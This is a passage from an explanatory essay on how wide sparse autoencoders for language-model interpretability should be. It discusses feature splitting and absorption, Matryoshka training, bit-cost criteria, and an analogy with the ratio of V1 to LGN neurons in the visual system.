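To find out what the new units did, Leask and colleagues compared each unit in a larger autoencoder with its closest match in a smaller one. They called a unit novel if the inner product of their dictionary elements was below 0.7. Adding a novel unit to the smaller autoencoder tended to reduce its error, while adding any other unit tended to increase it, because the autoencoder then counted the same content twice. Those other units had to replace their matches instead.

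Of the 1,536 units in the larger autoencoder, 657 were novel compared with the autoencoder half its size. The other 879 represented roughly the same features as the smaller autoencoder's 768 units. A narrow autoencoder therefore misses some features completely. For example, one novel unit responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder had no similar unit, and its error was 3.29 where that unit was active, compared with 2.70 elsewhere.

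The remaining units mostly divide up existing features, a pattern Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their 512-unit autoencoder had one unit for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their 4,096-unit autoencoder had three, which responded most to letters, digits and encoded plain text, respectively. One San Francisco unit in Templeton and colleagues' smallest autoencoder became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger autoencoders also had a group of earthquake units with no counterpart in the smallest.

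Splitting can reveal unexpected distinctions, such as the one a one-layer language model makes between base64 that encodes text and other base64. It can also be excessive. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred units that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

Width also affects which features end up in the same unit. Suppose a network has one direction for "animal" and another, at right angles to it, for whatever is special about dogs, and half the animals in the text are dogs. Both features have a strength of 1 when present. If the autoencoder has just one unit for all this, the direction with the lowest error is

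$$0.85 \times \text{animal} + 0.53 \times \text{dog}.$$

This leaves an average squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.5 for a pure animal direction. The narrow autoencoder merges the two features because they tend to occur together, and its "animal" unit responds more strongly to dogs than to cats.

With a second unit, the autoencoder could represent each feature separately. A dog would then activate both units, with coefficients that add up to 2. But if the second unit represents "animal and dog" as one combined direction, a dog activates only that unit, with a coefficient of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower, so the "animal" unit responds to every animal except dogs. This is called feature absorption, and it makes the unit less reliable for detecting animals.

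Matryoshka training is meant to prevent absorption. It trains nested sets of units, from the first few up to the full width, so that each set reconstructs the activations as well as it can on its own. In the example, the first unit would have to represent every animal by itself, so it would have to respond to dogs too. The disadvantage is that training the first units to work without the rest pushes them to merge features, as in a narrow autoencoder.

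McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, but they still list whether it resolves splitting as an open question. *Beyond SAEs* also provides mixed evidence. It measures how closely the elements match between two training runs that differ only in their random starting point. With 32 active units, Matryoshka autoencoders scored 0.67 and TopK ones 0.88, although both explained about 95% of the variance.

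### Is there a right width?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder with unlimited width would find an ideal set of features, and that narrower ones give a coarser version of that set. If so, the exact width would not matter much. They also considered that there may be no correct number of features.

Leask and colleagues' results favour the second view. They define a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. Small autoencoders don't meet this definition because they are incomplete, as the novel units show, and large ones don't because many of their units are combinations that can be divided further.

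They illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six units, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active, while nine units, one for each combination, need only one active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, even if colour and shape are independent. The effect grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten independent properties with three values each need only 30 units, but they have 59,049 combinations. An autoencoder could therefore be made much wider without finding anything new.

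To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 dictionary elements of a large one. The new autoencoder had 2,304 units and described each element with about four of them. The element for Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people and Germany. When a language model had to match a list of these parts to one of five descriptions, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is good evidence that many elements have meaningful parts, although the parts explained only 55% of the variance of the elements.

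Curved features are another reason why extra units may never run out of work. GPT-2 seems to represent the days of the week on a loop, for example. Suppose a feature is a point on a circle of radius 1, and $N$ units have evenly spaced directions around it. Each point lies between two neighbouring directions, and a weighted sum of those two rebuilds it exactly. The average sum of the coefficients is

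$$\frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N},$$

which is 1.27 for 4 units, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. The penalty keeps falling towards 1 but never reaches it, so each additional unit makes the code look slightly better, although the circle has been the same all along.

For a circle, the gain soon becomes negligible, because doubling the number of units cuts the excess over 1 by a factor of about four. But if a feature varies in $D$ independent ways, the spacing between $N$ units shrinks only as $N^{-1/D}$, and the excess as $N^{-2/D}$. When $D = 10$, doubling the number of units removes only 13% of the excess. Such a feature could take up a huge number of units that might otherwise have represented rare concepts. A low error would then be weak evidence that the autoencoder has found most of the features.

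There is some evidence, however, that the number of features can plateau as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on an artificial task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the width of the network. With a weak penalty it kept growing, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. Nobody knows whether the number would also plateau in a language model, where the task has no comparable limit.

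A different criterion can give a finite answer even if the error keeps falling. As with images, a wider dictionary needs more bits to specify which elements are active. For GPT-2 small, each doubling of the width costs about one extra bit per active unit, or roughly 44 bits per token. The lower error saves bits in return. If the error shrinks in the same proportion in all 768 dimensions, going from error $E_1$ to $E_2$ saves

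$$\frac{768}{2}\,\log_2\frac{E_1}{E_2}$$

bits. Doubling from 6,144 to 12,288 units saves about 61 bits, which is more than it costs. Doubling from 49,152 to 98,304 saves only 33 and costs about 60, because slightly more units are also active. By this measure the best factor would be about 64. The calculation is rough, since it treats all units as equally common, but it does suggest that the reconstruction error alone makes very wide autoencoders look better than they are.

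### V1's ratio and the expansion factor

Researchers who build sparse autoencoders often cite Olshausen and Field for their method, not for V1's ratio of neurons to inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes that method and sparse autoencoders as sharing a mathematical template, applied to images in one case and to activations in the other. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes an important difference in a footnote. In Olshausen and Field's work, neurons are the sparse factors that explain images, while in a sparse autoencoder, neurons are the data and the features explain them. Neither source uses V1 to recommend a width.

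The footnote matters for the ratio because it puts neurons on opposite sides of the division:

| | V1 | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Number on top | V1 neurons, whatever their role | Hidden units, dead or alive |
| Number on the bottom | LGN neurons | Numbers in each list of activations |
| Negative values | None in either population | Usually in the input, never in the units |
| What limits the size | Growth, space and energy | Computing, training data and dead units |
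| What an unused unit costs | Upkeep for life | Mainly wasted training |

Applying these researchers' method for language models to V1 would mean recording from V1 neurons and training an autoencoder on their activity. The expansion factor would then be the number of autoencoder units per V1 neuron. With an expansion factor of 8 and 244 V1 neurons per LGN neuron, the autoencoder would have 8 × 244, or about 1,950, units for each LGN neuron.

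Unlike a language model's main activations, the autoencoder's units can't be negative. A fair comparison would therefore merge ON and OFF cells in the LGN but not in V1, which doubles V1's ratio to 488.

Despite these differences, there is a reasonable case for the analogy. The LGN and a layer of a language model are both fairly narrow channels that may carry many sparse features. V1 and a sparse autoencoder both spread that input over a much larger population in which few units are active at once. In V1, this works with a population hundreds of times larger than its input. So an expansion factor in the hundreds is not absurd in itself for a sparse autoencoder, and units that are almost always silent do not necessarily indicate a problem.

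Larger image dictionaries and larger sparse autoencoders both add new kinds of units and divide existing kinds more finely. The image dictionaries gain blobs, ridges and gratings, as well as more closely spaced versions of the elements they already had. The autoencoders gain units for earthquakes, as well as more units for San Francisco.

The balance between the two is probably different, however. Edges differ mainly in position, orientation and size, and the retina limits how finely V1 can divide these up. Text has a long tail of ever rarer people, places and phrases, so a wider autoencoder can go on finding new concepts for much longer. This may be why statistical tests on image patches favour ratios of only about 1 to 4, while GPT-2 small still benefits from a factor of 64 on the rough measure above. (The tests use different criteria, so the comparison shouldn't carry much weight.)

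A stronger objection is that a language model, according to the superposition hypothesis, has too few neurons for its features, while V1 appears to have more than it needs to represent its features separately. Researchers add units in a sparse autoencoder to make up for the language model's shortage. V1's overcompleteness ratio partly reflects other functions, such as reducing noise, that a sparse autoencoder doesn't perform.

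### Why not just use 244?

Applying a V1 ratio of 244 to the largest Gemma 3 model would give an autoencoder with about 1.3 million units (5,376 × 244). But the earlier adjustments to the same anatomical count put the overcompleteness ratio between 1.3 and 488, or about 7,000 to 2.6 million units. That range is wider than the range of widths in Gemma Scope 2, so it would not rule out any of them.

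The choice of animal and of what to count would add more uncertainty. *A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding* cites a 25-fold expansion in the cat, based on the number of axons leaving V1 compared with the number entering from the LGN. It also gives lower counts for the mouse than those used earlier, with 120,000 to 215,000 V1 neurons and about 20,000 LGN neurons, which makes the ratio 6 to 11 instead of 28. In the macaque, the ratio varies about tenfold between the centre of vision and the far periphery, and we can't tell from a language model which part of the visual field to copy.

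Copying how V1 scales would be a little more sensible than copying a single ratio from it. Across primates, the ratio of V1 neurons to LGN neurons seems to grow as the square root of the number of LGN neurons. If autoencoders followed that rule, the expansion factor would be about 2.9 times as high for the largest Gemma 3 model as for the smallest. Gemma Scope 2 instead keeps widths fixed across models, so its expansion factor is 8.4 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

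But the usual explanation for the primate rule depends on the geometry of edges, which has no obvious equivalent in text. The forum post on *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests another rule, based on evidence that models can store a number of facts proportional to the square of their activation width. This rule gives 67 million features for a width of 8,200, and its expansion factor grows in proportion to the width. There is no good reason to prefer the primate rule, so using it would also be a guess.

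Even a perfect count of V1's features would not settle how wide a sparse autoencoder should be. A language model trained on the whole internet surely has more concepts to represent than one trained only on chess games, but if their activations have the same width, any fixed expansion factor would give both models' autoencoders the same number of units. For V1 itself, *Coding static natural images using spiking event times* calls the best degree of overcompleteness unknown, and says that finding it would first require working out what V1 does.

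The finding about concept frequency is a better starting point because it comes from the language model rather than an animal. Someone who wants a dedicated unit for a concept that appears once in a million tokens should plan for about a million live units, plus extra to allow for any dead ones. This estimate doesn't depend on the activation width, so the expansion factor may be the wrong quantity to choose.
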